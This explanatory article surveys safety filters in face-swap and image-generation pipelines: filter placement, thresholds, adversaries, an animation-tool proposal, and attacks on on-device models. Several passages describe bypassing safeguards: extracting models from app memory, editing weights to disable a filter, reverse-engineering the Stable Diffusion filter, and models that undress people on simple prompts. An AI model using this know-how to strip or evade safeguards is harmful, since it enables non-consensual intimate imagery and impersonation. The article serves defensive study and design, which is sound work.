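# Safety filters built into face-swap pipelines, and their limits

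## How face-swap models work and where a filter can be placed

A face swap replaces one person's face in an image or video with another's, while keeping the original pose, expression and lighting. The inserted face is the source face, and the picture being edited is the target image. People use the technique for satire and memes, and sometimes to hide a bystander's identity without blurring the face. It became notorious at the end of 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in (Mirsky and Lee, 2020, *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*).

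The original face-swap method worked for only one pair of people at a time, so a user had to collect footage of both and train a model on it. Many newer models accept any two faces, in some cases from a single picture of each. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists versions small enough for phones and microcontrollers. Most of the effort that once put off casual users is gone, and a swap no longer has to run on a company's server, where the company could check it.

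### The steps of a swap

The generator, the trained model that produces the altered image, is only one step in a chain of programs called the pipeline. Mirsky and Lee reduce the chain to four steps: detect and crop the face, extract an intermediate description of it, generate a new face, and blend that face back into the picture. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which documents the open-source program of that name, gives the fullest account of the rest of the pipeline around the generator.

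First a detector finds the face. A second network marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the mouth. The program then calculates the shift, rotation and scaling that best align those points with a standard template, so that every face is upright and the same size for the next step. A segmentation network can also mark which pixels belong to the face and which belong to a hand or glasses in front of it.

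Next, in most current systems, a face-recognition network converts the source face into an identity embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. *ID-Eraser* (2026) describes extracting identity from the source and injecting it into the target as the dominant design for modern face swapping. In practice, the embedding also carries some unwanted information about the source's lighting or expression, and several of the methods that Li and colleagues review exist mainly to prevent this.

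The generator then receives the aligned crop of the target image together with the source's embedding. In SimSwap, for example, a widely used model, an encoder compresses the target crop into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe the picture at a coarser level. The model subtracts each map's mean μ, divides by its spread σ, and then applies a new spread σ′ and mean μ′ computed from the source's embedding, so a map *x* becomes σ′(*x* − μ)/σ + μ′. A decoder turns the adjusted maps back into a face with the target's pose and the source's identity. Diffusion models, the newest family, start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by the embedding. Some keep everything outside the face fixed and regenerate only the face.

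The older method, used by DeepFaceLab, trains one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of the two people, instead of using a general-purpose embedding. It then passes the target's face through the encoder and the source's decoder. The source's identity is stored in that decoder's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so swapping in a new person requires training again.

The last step is blending. The program reverses the alignment to put the new face where the old one was, matches its colour to the surrounding skin and smooths the seam. It also sharpens the result, because generated faces tend to lack moles, wrinkles and other fine detail.

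### Reenactment, and a confusion of terms

Face reenactment uses much of the same machinery as face swapping, but it keeps the face's identity, which a swap would change, and makes the face move with another person's expressions. It can make a politician's portrait deliver a speech that an actor performed.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the two inputs. In reenactment, Li and colleagues use "source" for the face that is animated and "driving image" for the image that supplies the movement. Mirsky and Lee use "source" for the face that supplies the movement and "target" for the one that is animated, as does *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021). *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) avoids the conflict by using "driver" and "driven". Terms vary even for swaps. Petrov and colleagues call the target image the "destination",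 while Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, use "target face" for the face that is inserted.

This difference in wording matters when someone writes a rule for a filter. In a face swap, the rule "no real person as the source" protects the person whose likeness would be inserted. In a reenactment, as Mirsky and Lee use the terms, the same rule makes the filter check the actor and ignore the person whose portrait will be animated. From here on, "source face" means the face whose identity goes into a swap, and "target image" means the picture that the swap alters.

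### What people do with it

The abuse most closely tied to face swaps is synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made with AI and without their consent. An abuser needs only a clothed photo of the victim, often from social media, and a nude picture of somebody else. Wired and Indicator, cited by Daffalla and colleagues, counted publicly reported incidents in 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students.

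Impersonation is the other large category. Mirsky and Lee describe attackers who pose as a colleague or relative, possibly in a live conversation, to get access to money or a computer network. Face swaps can also fool face-verification software. In *FaceSwapGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 source faces with 10 target images to make 1,000 swaps with each of two models, then submitted them to three commercial face-verification services. The services matched between 91.6% and 99.9% of the swaps to the source person, depending on the service and the model. The experiment tested only face matching. A real login may also check that a live person is in front of the camera, although the same team cites earlier work in which both models did well against such checks.

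### Four places for a safeguard

Suppose someone uploads a colleague's holiday portrait to a hosted face-swap service as the source face, with a nude picture as the target image. A developer who wants to prevent uses like this can act at four points: access to the generator, its input images, its weights, and its output image.

The first safeguard is to control access to the model. The service can require an account, limit the number of requests and ban people who break its rules. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI opened its video model Sora 2 to a limited group by invitation. A stricter option is an embedded generator, which runs as an internal step of a larger program and which users are not meant to call directly. Users can then reach the generator only through the program's upload form. All the checks around the generator depend on this restriction, since anyone who can call it directly can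 skip them.

The input filter checks the two pictures before the generator runs and can stop the upload. It might apply a nudity classifier to the target image, or compare the portrait's identity embedding with those of a list of protected people. A service meant for animated characters could test whether the portrait is a photograph or a rendering, which is an image computed by graphics software from a 3D model. For Sora 2, OpenAI restricted image uploads that feature a photorealistic person, a much broader rule than a check for particular people. An input filter also saves computation, because the generator never runs on a rejected upload.

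If both pictures pass the earlier checks, they reach the generator, where the safeguard can be part of the model's weights. A developer can train the model to produce a blank or useless picture for certain inputs. This safeguard needs no separate program and is included in every copy of the model, but people who can retrain their copy may be able to remove it.

Last, an output filter checks the finished image before the user receives it. In the example, it would run a nudity classifier on the swap and withhold the picture. Some developers choose a weaker response. Daffalla and colleagues found an app that blurred the private parts but still delivered the image. They counted the swap as successful because the body was still mostly nude.

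Large services combine these checks. According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the service can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate monitoring model then examines the generator's text and image inputs, and later the finished picture, and can block either.

The right place for a check depends on what it looks for. A check for whether the source was a photograph or a rendering belongs at the input, because the generator redraws the face and removes most traces of how the original picture was made. Nudity is visible in both the input and the output, and identity seems to be as well. The match rates that Wang and colleagues measured are a problem for face verification, but they also imply that a recognition network in an output filter could still identify the person whose face was used. Filtering is harder when neither upload is forbidden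 by itself. A service that accepts both portraits and artistic nudes cannot judge the two files separately and has to test the combination or the result.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these filters are classifiers, which give each image a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood that the image is forbidden. The developer picks a threshold *t*, and the program blocks every image whose score is at least *t*.

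A false positive is an allowed image that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a forbidden image that it lets through. No threshold eliminates both, because the scores of allowed and forbidden images overlap. For example, a beach photograph may score higher than a dimly lit nude. Raising the threshold blocks fewer beach photographs but lets more nudes through, and lowering it does the reverse. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for students of machine learning, gives the example of a spam filter, where the choice of threshold changes how many legitimate emails the filter catches by mistake and how much spam it misses.

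Suppose a filter checks 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are forbidden. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 5 forbidden images and wrongly blocks 4% of the rest, or 396 legitimate uploads. After complaints, the developer raises the threshold to 0.8. The filter now wrongly blocks only 99 uploads, but it misses 20 forbidden images, four times as many as before. More than half of all blocked uploads are still legitimate, because legitimate uploads are so much more common. A filter with a respectable error rate on a balanced test set can therefore annoy many users in service, which puts steady pressure on developers to loosen it.

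Identity checks also have thresholds, but raising one may block more people rather than fewer. Wang and colleagues count two faces as the same person when the distance between their embeddings is below a set value, so a filter built on that rule finds more matches as the value increases.

A service can also use different thresholds for different kinds of content. OpenAI describes especially strict moderation thresholds for Sora 2 content that involves minors, which means accepting more false positives where a false negative would do the most damage. Even a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups of people. Daffalla and colleagues cite earlier findings that nudity detectors perform differently across skin tones and sexes, a difference that one error rate for a whole test set can hide.

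### Three adversaries

How well a filter works depends on who is using the app. An interface-bound user works only through a program's normal screens and cannot alter it. The idea comes from research on domestic abuse. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) drew on focus groups and interviews with 39 survivors and 50 professionals who work with them, and found that many attacks needed no technical skill. The abuser used the victim's phone or account through its standard interface. Daffalla and colleagues apply the idea to face-swap apps. Their attacker supplies a victim's portrait and a nude picture, runs the swap, and does not try to defeat the app's safety mechanisms, if it has any. Even a plain nudity filter may stop such a person, but many apps do not have one.

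A user who can modify software on their own machine can carry out what security researchers call a "man-at-the-end" attack. In *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications*, Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2025) define this as an attack in which the attacker has full access to the software, complete control of the computer it runs on, and tools for taking programs apart. The defender can put protections inside the software or move the sensitive part to a trusted server. Canavese and colleagues adopt the field's usual assumption that protections inside the software delay an attack but cannot prevent it. Under that assumption, a user who has the face-swap program on their own disk can eventually extract the generator embedded in it.

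The third adversary, who may never touch the software, sends a filter one image after another, watches which ones pass, and adapts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "query access" for the ability to submit inputs and receive the model's answers. An attack that relies on query access alone is "black-box". An attack with full knowledge of the system is "white-box", and NIST includes in this category adaptive attacks, which take account of the defences in use. An attacker can also learn a little about where the filter's threshold lies from each refusal. Some attackers make changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that move its score across the threshold. A filter's error rate on ordinary uploads is a poor guide to how it will perform against this adversary, who deliberately searches for false negatives.

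People move between these roles. Freed and colleagues found that abusers without technical skill also downloaded ready-made spying apps, and a face-swap program can spread the same way. One capable person removes the filter and posts the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it is an interface-bound user of a program with no filter.

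## The 2022 proposal to hide a deepfake step inside an animation tool

An embedded generator suits software whose users want something other than the generated picture. In *Generative 3D Animation Pipelines*, Girbig, Ou and Rothe (2022) described one such tool, which copies an actor's facial expressions onto a 3D character. A deepfake model inside the tool would produce a video, but the animator would receive only the numbers that move the character's face. The short position paper, from LMU Munich, was written for the 2022 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. It also lists safeguards concerning access, inputs, weights and outputs.

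### From an actor's face to a character's controls

A 3D character's face is a mesh, a surface made of connected points called vertices. Animators usually shape it with a rig, a set of controls that each move many vertices together, for example to open the jaw or raise an eyebrow. Facial retargeting means finding the control settings that give the character the same expression as an actor in every frame of a video. It involves a lot of manual work, which Girbig and colleagues attribute partly to incompatible rigs and low-resolution recordings.

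In the proposed method, a deepfake model first alters a rendering of the character with a neutral face so that it shows the actor's expression. A second neural network then estimates the control settings that would make the rendered 3D model look as much like the altered picture as possible.

The intermediate picture solves a problem with training data. To learn the second step, a network needs examples that pair a picture with the correct control settings. A program can easily generate these for a 3D character by setting the controls at random and rendering the result, but nobody knows the correct settings for an actor, because a human face has no rig. A network trained only on renderings also tends to do worse on camera footage, a problem called the domain gap. The deepfake step narrows this gap by turning footage into pictures that resemble the training renderings.

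Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Deepfakes to Close the Domain Gap between Real and Synthetic Images*, built a working pipeline on this principle at Stanford and Epic Games. Like DeepFaceLab, it has one shared encoder *E* and two decoders, one for renderings and one for footage of a real person. The encoder and the decoder for renderings, *D*, turn each video frame *I* into an image *D*(*E*(*I*)) that resembles a rendering. The program then searches for the head pose *p* and control settings *w* whose rendering *F*(*p*, *w*) is closest to that image, minimising ‖*F*(*p*, *w*) − *D*(*E*(*I*))‖. The search took 10 to 30 seconds per frame and needed no manual supervision.

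Cartoon characters are harder because their eyes and mouths do not line up with an actor's. In *Deep Learning-Based Facial Retargeting Using Local Patches*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle this by cutting out the eyes and mouth and reenacting each separately. Both projects suggest that the two-step idea from Munich was sound as animation technology.

The Munich prototype covered only the second step. It took a 3D character and a finished deepfake video as inputs, and Girbig and colleagues state that they did not build the deepfake algorithm into it. They interviewed ten professional 3D animators, who on average expected the tool to save more than half the time they spend on facial animation. No timed comparison supports that estimate. The animators were also more positive about the use of deepfakes than the researchers had expected, but they are not the people a misused tool would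 harm. Nobody built or tested any of the filters, so the case for them is supported only by reasoning.

### Which of the two inputs to check

The paper uses the term "deepfakes" throughout, but the step it describes is closer to face reenactment than to face swapping, because the character keeps its identity and only its expression changes. This difference determines what an input filter should look for. The actor's video always shows a real person, so a filter that rejected real people there would reject every legitimate job. But if someone supplied a photograph of a real person in place of the character, the model would make that person's portrait copy the actor's performance. Girbig and colleagues therefore want the filter to check whether the character image is a rendering or a photograph. They believe such a filter is feasible but offer no evidence.

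An animation tool may not need the filter for ordinary users, because it already has the 3D model. The program could render the neutral face itself and accept no outside pictures, so someone using only the interface could not supply a photograph. The filter would then matter mainly against people who tamper with the program.

Another way to restrict the input is to train a separate model for each character, as Choi and colleagues do. Their decoder can draw only the character it was trained on, and the tool takes no character image when it runs. Training takes about 13 hours, whereas the Munich proposal was meant to work with virtually any character straight away. Anyone able to do the training could also train a decoder on footage of a real person, so the restriction affects only people who receive a finished model.

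A rule that allows only renderings also fits just one of the uses Girbig and colleagues consider. They ask whether a face swap could add landmarks to an actor's face to make it easier to track, and they suggest generating several 3D face models from a single picture. Both ideas could require the software to alter or copy a real person's face. A developer who added them to the same tool would have to relax the rule or write a different one for each function.

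### Direct and indirect use

The proposal's central idea is a distinction between direct and indirect use of a generator. In direct use, the user makes the synthetic video and can do anything with it. In indirect use, the generator runs inside the program, where the average user cannot reach it. The prototype was direct use by this definition, because somebody had to make the deepfake video elsewhere and load it.

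Someone who uses the finished tool only through its interface gets a moving 3D character and never handles the realistic video an abuser would want. The term "average user" excludes a man-at-the-end attacker, who could extract the generator or record its output.

Some features that would help animators would also make the deepfake step harder to hide. Girbig and colleagues point out that the synthetic video can serve as a reference during animation, but the user would then see it and could record it from the screen. They also consider a control for the strength of the deepfake model, and a feedback loop in which the animator corrects a pose and the program learns from the correction. The feedback loop doesn't pose this risk because it works on the 3D model. To keep the generator's use indirect, a developer would have to show the animator only the 3D character and delete the intermediate frames.

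### Refusal, filtering and tracing

Hiding the generator does not stop users from submitting forbidden inputs, so the paper adds two safeguards. The first is to train the generator to return an invalid output, such as a black image or an error message, when the character image shows a real human. The second is a separate filter that stops the program immediately when it detects a forbidden input.

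Girbig and colleagues say there is an argument that a separate filter is safer than a refusal trained into the generator, but they do not explain it. One possible reason is that a developer can test and update a filter without retraining the generator. Girbig and colleagues also raise the main objection, which is that users might disconnect the filter because it is a separate part. A developer could use both, so that a user who removed the filter would still face the trained-in refusal.

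They would also like the filter to recognise the misuse of 3D characters, which is much harder. Their examples are trademarked characters animated without permission, children's characters in horror films intended to frighten children, and pornography. The filter receives a neutral picture of the character, which is the same whether the animator is working on a children's film or a pornographic parody of it. The offending scene may not exist until the user exports the animation and adds bodies, sets and cameras in other software. A list of protected characters might catch some trademark cases, but it would also block licensed studios unless they could prove their rights. The paper leaves these problems to ethical debate and the law.

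Two further proposals are meant to make misuse traceable. The first is to watermark the synthetic video and record the history of the input material in a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The idea comes from a system for news organisations, which mark their genuine videos so that others can match a clip to its original. It fits an embedded generator less well, because the animator exports control settings and graphics software then draws every frame afresh, so no watermark from the intermediate video reaches the finished film. The watermark would be useful only if someone extracted the intermediate video after it was marked.

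The second is to leave the generator out of the tool and offer it as a plugin that users could download only after proving their identity. Girbig and colleagues presume that this would help forensic analysis of malicious cases. A download log by itself would tell investigators who has the plugin, but wouldn't let them connect any of those people to a particular video.

Model fingerprinting can link a generated picture to the user whose copy of the model produced it. *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (2020) describes a scheme that gives each user a slightly different copy of the generator. An encoder turns the user's fingerprint into numbers that adjust the generator's internal filters, and a decoder can later recover the fingerprint from the copy's pictures. The developer keeps a database of each user's fingerprint. In the experiments, detection was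 almost perfect and the copies produced equally good pictures. According to *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers have since extended the approach to diffusion models, typically without retraining the model for each new copy.

For the Munich design, an advantage of a fingerprint over a watermark added in a separate step is that the fingerprint is part of the generator's weights, so pictures carry it even when someone runs the generator outside the animation tool. However, it identifies a copy of the plugin, not the person using it. If a user passes the plugin on, or a thief takes it, the database still lists the original downloader. Like the watermark, the fingerprint gives investigators no information about a film made from exported control settings.

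### Exchangeable models and control over them

Girbig and colleagues also like the plugin because its modular design would let users replace an old deepfake model with a newer one. Deepfake models improve quickly, so this would extend the life of the program. This goal conflicts with most of their safeguards.

Suppose the tool ships with a generator trained to return a black image for real humans, and each copy carries its user's fingerprint. If the tool accepts any compatible plugin, the user can install a different generator that has neither safeguard. The provider controls its own plugin, as the paper notes, but not which other plugins users install. A filter in the main program would remain in place if the generator were replaced. But the plugin design makes it easier to run the generator without the main program, because a module that takes a picture and a video and returns a new video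 may work just as well outside the animation tool.

A developer could have the tool load only plugins with an approved digital signature. Users would then get newer models, but only from approved providers, and the program would have one more check that someone who controls the machine could try to remove. The paper does not discuss signatures, and its remarks on exchangeability concern the program's lifetime and features.

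Limiting the data that plugins can return may be a better compromise. If the tool accepts only control settings from its plugins, it cannot use a realistic video, whoever wrote the model. Users could then exchange models freely without turning the tool into a face-reenactment program. Somebody could still write a plugin that also makes videos, but it would have no advantage over existing standalone deepfake software.

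### Outputs that contain no realistic image

The paper's remaining safeguard is to avoid making realistic video. Girbig and colleagues suggest making height maps instead, in which each pixel stores the height of a surface rather than a colour, or lists of vertex offsets, which state how far each point of the mesh has moved from its neutral position. They mention this only briefly and leave open whether a deepfake algorithm can turn expressions into depth maps.

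Lin and colleagues compared an ordinary face texture with one that divides the face into flat coloured regions. With the coloured regions, the search for control settings converged faster and depended less on its starting point. In a test where the correct answer was known, the search reached it with the coloured regions but gave poor results with the more photorealistic texture. In that pipeline, at least, making the intermediate picture useless as a deepfake also improved the animation.

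Training a model with two decoders still produces one that can draw the real person, alongside the one that draws the rendering. Lin and colleagues used this second decoder to collect realistic skin textures. Choi and colleagues used theirs in a test that turned renderings of cartoon characters back into pictures of the actor's eyes and mouth. The finished animation tool does not need this decoder, so a cautious developer would leave it out.

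A method can also skip the intermediate picture. Moser, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised video-driven facial animation transfer for production*, train an image-translation model of the same general kind but read the animation values directly from its internal code, the compressed description its encoder produces. This seems to be somewhat less accurate. Choi and colleagues tried both approaches in their own system and found that expressions were more accurate with generated pictures than with the code, but they show only example images and give no error figures.

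They do give figures for whole systems. In a test that transferred animation between two cartoon characters, their reimplementation of the method by Moser and colleagues had 1.8 times the average vertex error of an older picture-based method in one direction and 5.6 times in the other. But the older method was designed for transfers between characters, so the picture step may not account for the whole difference.

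Commercial tools have meanwhile moved to control values. MetaHuman Animator, part of Epic Games' Unreal Engine, turns footage of an actor into an animation. For facial footage, Epic Games lists a face detector, a head-pose tracker and a solver among the models involved, but no image generator. The tool exports control curves, which record the value of each facial control over time. Epic Games describes these curves as the basic stored form of a MetaHuman's facial animation. In the documented workflow, the user never receives a synthetic video of a face.

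NVIDIA's Audio2Face comes even closer to the suggestion from Munich, since it really does produce vertex offsets. It works from recorded speech and needs no video of an actor. NVIDIA's *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) explains that the network predicts how the skin, tongue, jaw and eyes move, and that a solver converts the motion into weights for blendshapes. A blendshape is a stored deformation of the face, such as a full smile. If *v*₀ is the neutral mesh and Δ*v*ᵢ the offset that belongs to blendshape *i*, the animated face is approximately

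*v* = *v*₀ + *w*₁Δ*v*₁ + *w*₂Δ*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙΔ*v*ₙ,

where each weight *w*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If a full smile raises the corner of the mouth by 8 millimetres, a weight of 0.5 raises it by 4. The solver picks the weights that best reproduce the predicted offsets, with penalties for large weights and for sudden jumps between frames. NVIDIA's model card accordingly gives the output as blendshape coefficients over time.

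The conversion matters because vertex offsets are specific to one face, while the weights can drive any character with equivalent blendshapes. The weights also contain no picture of anyone. Someone who stole a file of them would learn when the jaw opened and the brows rose, which is of little use for impersonation without a 3D model to apply them to.

These products show that the last safeguard is practical. Where they suffice, there is no deepfake generator to hide or filter. The products do not yet do everything promised in the 2022 design. For characters outside the MetaHuman system, Epic Games has users export the animation on a skeleton with the actor's proportions and then retarget it. Audio2Face needs a character with matching blendshapes, and *Audio2Face-3D* reports that the system's upper-face and eye movements look simple because the network processes only a short stretch of audio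 at a time. A studio with an oddly proportioned cartoon character and an actor's video may still prefer a method that uses images as an intermediate step.

Control values also do not protect a person whose face is already on the 3D model. Epic Games' *MetaHuman 5.8 is now available*, the announcement of a 2026 release, recommends the software for characters made from scans, and the company's *Mesh to MetaHuman* describes building a character's identity from video footage. Lin and colleagues produced textured 3D likenesses within an hour from phone videos and celebrity interviews on YouTube. Someone could animate such a likeness with ordinary control curves. The filter that tells renderings from photographs would not prevent this either, because it would correctly classify the character as a rendering.

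A check for likeness would have to run earlier, when the user creates the character. That may be easier to enforce than a filter inside the animation program. In the process Epic Games documents, the user's machine fits a standard head to the scan, but a cloud service then builds the character, and the user couldn't alter a check that ran on that server.

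## Face-swap software on the user's own machine

How well a developer can enforce a filter depends on where the model runs and in what form users receive it. Some developers keep the model on a server and let users upload pictures. Others ship an encrypted or scrambled model inside an app, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

| | Model on a server | Protected model inside an app | Downloadable weights |
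|---|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | An account and a program or web page for sending pictures | A complete but disguised copy of the model | A complete, readable copy, usually with the code that runs it |
| What the user could change | Only the pictures and requests they send | The app around the model, and the model itself after extracting it | Everything, including the filter and the weights |
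| What the provider can log | Every request, upload and result | Whatever the app reports back, as long as the user lets it | Downloads from the official page |
| What the provider can revoke | Any account, or the whole model | Accounts and updates, but not a copy that works offline | Future downloads only |

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an early large study of models inside phone apps, points out that a model run locally works without a network connection, saves the developer server costs and seldom needs to send private data off the phone. With a local face-swap app, people can edit family photos without uploading them to a company. But the company never receives an abuser's photos either, so it can't log them.

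So far, most abuse seems to go through servers. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) note that tools for making sexual images of real people typically run on cloud services, so users need no technical skill.

### When a hosted filter is optional

A provider that runs the generator itself can tighten the filter for every user at once or exempt some of them. VModel, a company that runs image models for its customers, offers a face-swap model with a safety checker against nudity, violence and other unsafe content. According to its documentation, the checker is on for people who use the model through the website, but customers who call the model from their own programs through an API can switch it off. VModel explains that the checker sometimes blocks safe pictures and that a customer may prefer a different checker.

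That is reasonable for a business with a better filter of its own. But the public then depends on whatever filter the customer chooses to install, and users of the customer's app can't easily tell which filter, if any, it has. VModel still receives every request, so it could notice misuse and close an account, but only after some of the images had been made.

### Taking models out of apps

Sun and colleagues studied how many apps protect their machine-learning models and how well the protection works. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and wrote a program to search them for machine-learning software and model files. It found 1,468 apps with a model on the device. This is probably an undercount, because the program missed 30 of 219 apps known to contain models.

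To recognise encryption, they measured each file's entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₀ log₂ *p*₀ + *p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*₂₅₅ log₂ *p*₂₅₅),

which reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Encrypted files look random and come very close to 8, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. With a threshold of 7.99, the researchers found that 602 of the apps, or 41%, did not encrypt their models at all. Anyone could copy those straight out of the installation package.

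For apps with encrypted models, Sun and colleagues ran the app and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted copy. Encryption alone cannot prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt a model before using it. The attack worked on 66% of the protected apps. This figure presumably covers only the apps they managed to run, since the 18 distinct models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of the apps with protected models. The researchers kept the attack simple to match a knowledgeable but not extremely skilled attacker, and they regard their result as a lower bound.

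Later results are mixed. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an automatic tool that extracted models from apps and ran 82.73% of them. It also describes a way to recover models even when developers have compiled them into program code, leaving no separate model file to steal. In a pilot for *THEMIS* (2025), a system for marking the ownership of app models, an earlier method of reading decrypted models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted ones. Developers write their own decryption routines, and a generic tool doesn't recognise all of them. The studies used different apps and methods, so their percentages don't show a trend, but they suggest that unusual protection defeats ready-made tools.

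These studies covered app models in general, and many of those that Sun and colleagues extracted recognise faces or read bank cards. The results should still apply to a face-swap generator, because it must also be in memory in usable form when it runs. Safety filters are even easier to bypass when apps share a model. If ten face-swap apps license the same generator from one supplier, an attacker only needs to extract it from the app with the weakest protection, and can then run it without any of the apps' filters.

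A filter is often a small model itself, and a user may sometimes be able to make it useless by changing its weights, without extracting anything. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) tested how the models that Apple builds into its operating systems stand up to such changes. Of the 1,137 model files and bundles they collected, 368 had unencrypted learned parameters. On a virtual test device, they then edited 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts the user's interactions. Its answer flipped for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. They observed no check that would have detected the change while the device was running.

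The researchers used a jailbroken test device, meaning that they had removed Apple's restrictions on it. On an ordinary iPhone, these models are in a sealed part of the storage that nobody can write to while the phone is running, and the phone verifies the seal when it starts. The seal protects the models well against users who can only work through the phone's interface, and even against many attackers with high privileges. Without the seal, the device seems to accept any model weights stored there.

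### Secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory other programs on the device cannot read. A model that runs there is safe from a search of ordinary memory. Occlumency, an early design, puts the whole model inside the TEE. Because a TEE has limited memory, Occlumency must load the weights as needed and split up some of the calculations, according to *TensorShield* (2025).

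This is slow, and most later designs keep only part of the model in the TEE and the rest in ordinary memory, often with disguised weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a range of such designs. ShadowNet shuffles and rescales parts of the model. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights, or about 2,000 in a model with 100 million, and stores their original values in the TEE. The copy in ordinary memory is meant to be of little use without those values.

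Attackers have found weaknesses in some of the disguises. Many private models are public models that the developer has trained further, so their weight matrices still resemble the public ones. Shuffling and rescaling a matrix's columns changes their order and length but leaves their direction nearly the same. An attack called ArrowMatch uses this resemblance to match disguised columns with public ones. Face-swap developers who build on public image models would have the same problem.

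*Amulet* (2025) offers stronger protection. Its developers proved that the disguised weights reveal no information about the originals. The phone can run the disguised model on its graphics processor and needs the TEE only once before the calculation and once after it. Accuracy stays almost the same. The model takes at most 4.8 times as long as an unprotected one and is about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier scheme.

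Someone editing a single portrait may not mind that delay, but it adds up in video. A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, so an unprotected generator that takes one second per frame would need 12.5 minutes. If the factor of 4.8 held for face swapping, the protected version could take an hour.

Keeping the weights perfectly secret would solve only part of the problem. Designers of these schemes mainly want to stop competitors from stealing a model. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences and found that half of the proposed defences deal with intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the papers on attacks. Someone can misuse a face-swap model without reading its weights, by sending it a forbidden picture and getting the swap back. If the filter runs in the ordinary part of the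 app and only the generator is in the TEE, a user who controls the phone may be able to bypass the filter by sending pictures directly to the generator.

The filter would therefore also have to run in the TEE, and the TEE would have to release only pictures that had passed it. In a design like Amulet, the two visits to the TEE come just before and just after the generator runs, which is where an input filter and an output filter belong. Each filter would use some of the TEE's scarce memory and add to the delay.

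### Filters that users can leave out

Developers who publish their code and weights give up most of these protections. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, came with a safety filter that ran as a separate step after generation. Nobody had documented how the filter functions, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked it out from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

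The filter uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar embeddings. It compares the embedding *e* of the finished image with the stored embeddings *c*₁ to *c*₁₇ of 17 forbidden concepts. If the cosine similarity cos(*e*, *c*ᵢ) exceeds the threshold *t*ᵢ for any of them, the user receives a black image. The filter also stores embeddings of three "special care" concepts. When an image is close to one of these, the program lowers all 17 thresholds and so blocks more images.

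The developers had published only the embeddings, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues tested a long list of candidate words and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special ones stood for children. The filter therefore did not restrict violence or realistic pictures of real people. It also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's or Penelope Cruz's.

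The team behind the filter said it had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit material. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid reason but think the drawbacks outweighed it. Developers who wanted a safe app could not tell what the filter covered, but a determined attacker could still find out. They recommend open documentation of safeguards and a public list of known weaknesses, as is common in computer security.

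Better documentation helps people who want to keep the filter, but others can still leave it out because it is a separate step, as Girbig and colleagues warned. Rando and colleagues studied what the filter misses but did not measure how many people remove it. The filter still prevents accidents and gives honest developers a starting point.

Users who can't modify a model themselves can get one that someone else has modified. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. That article is mainly about cyberattacks. For intimate imagery, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate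 Image*, describe forum communities that trade resources and strategies as well as finished images, and report that technically skilled members are drawn to particular forums.

### Hugging Face in July 2026

Downloading weights and getting them to run still puts off many people. Hugging Face removes this obstacle with "Spaces", small web apps that let visitors try a model in the browser. The model then runs on a server, so visitors couldn't disable a safety filter if the Space's builder had included one.

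On June 25, 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They used a language model to search the source code of those that produce images or video for safety filters. It found output filters in only 3%, and no filters on prompts or uploaded images. Most of the filters it found were the Stable Diffusion safety checker from 2022.

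A missing filter would matter less if the models could not produce nudity, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one simple prompt to undress her, with no attempt to get around safeguards, and seven of the nine did so. These are general image editors rather than face-swap models, but the harm is of the same kind, and they don't need a nude target image.

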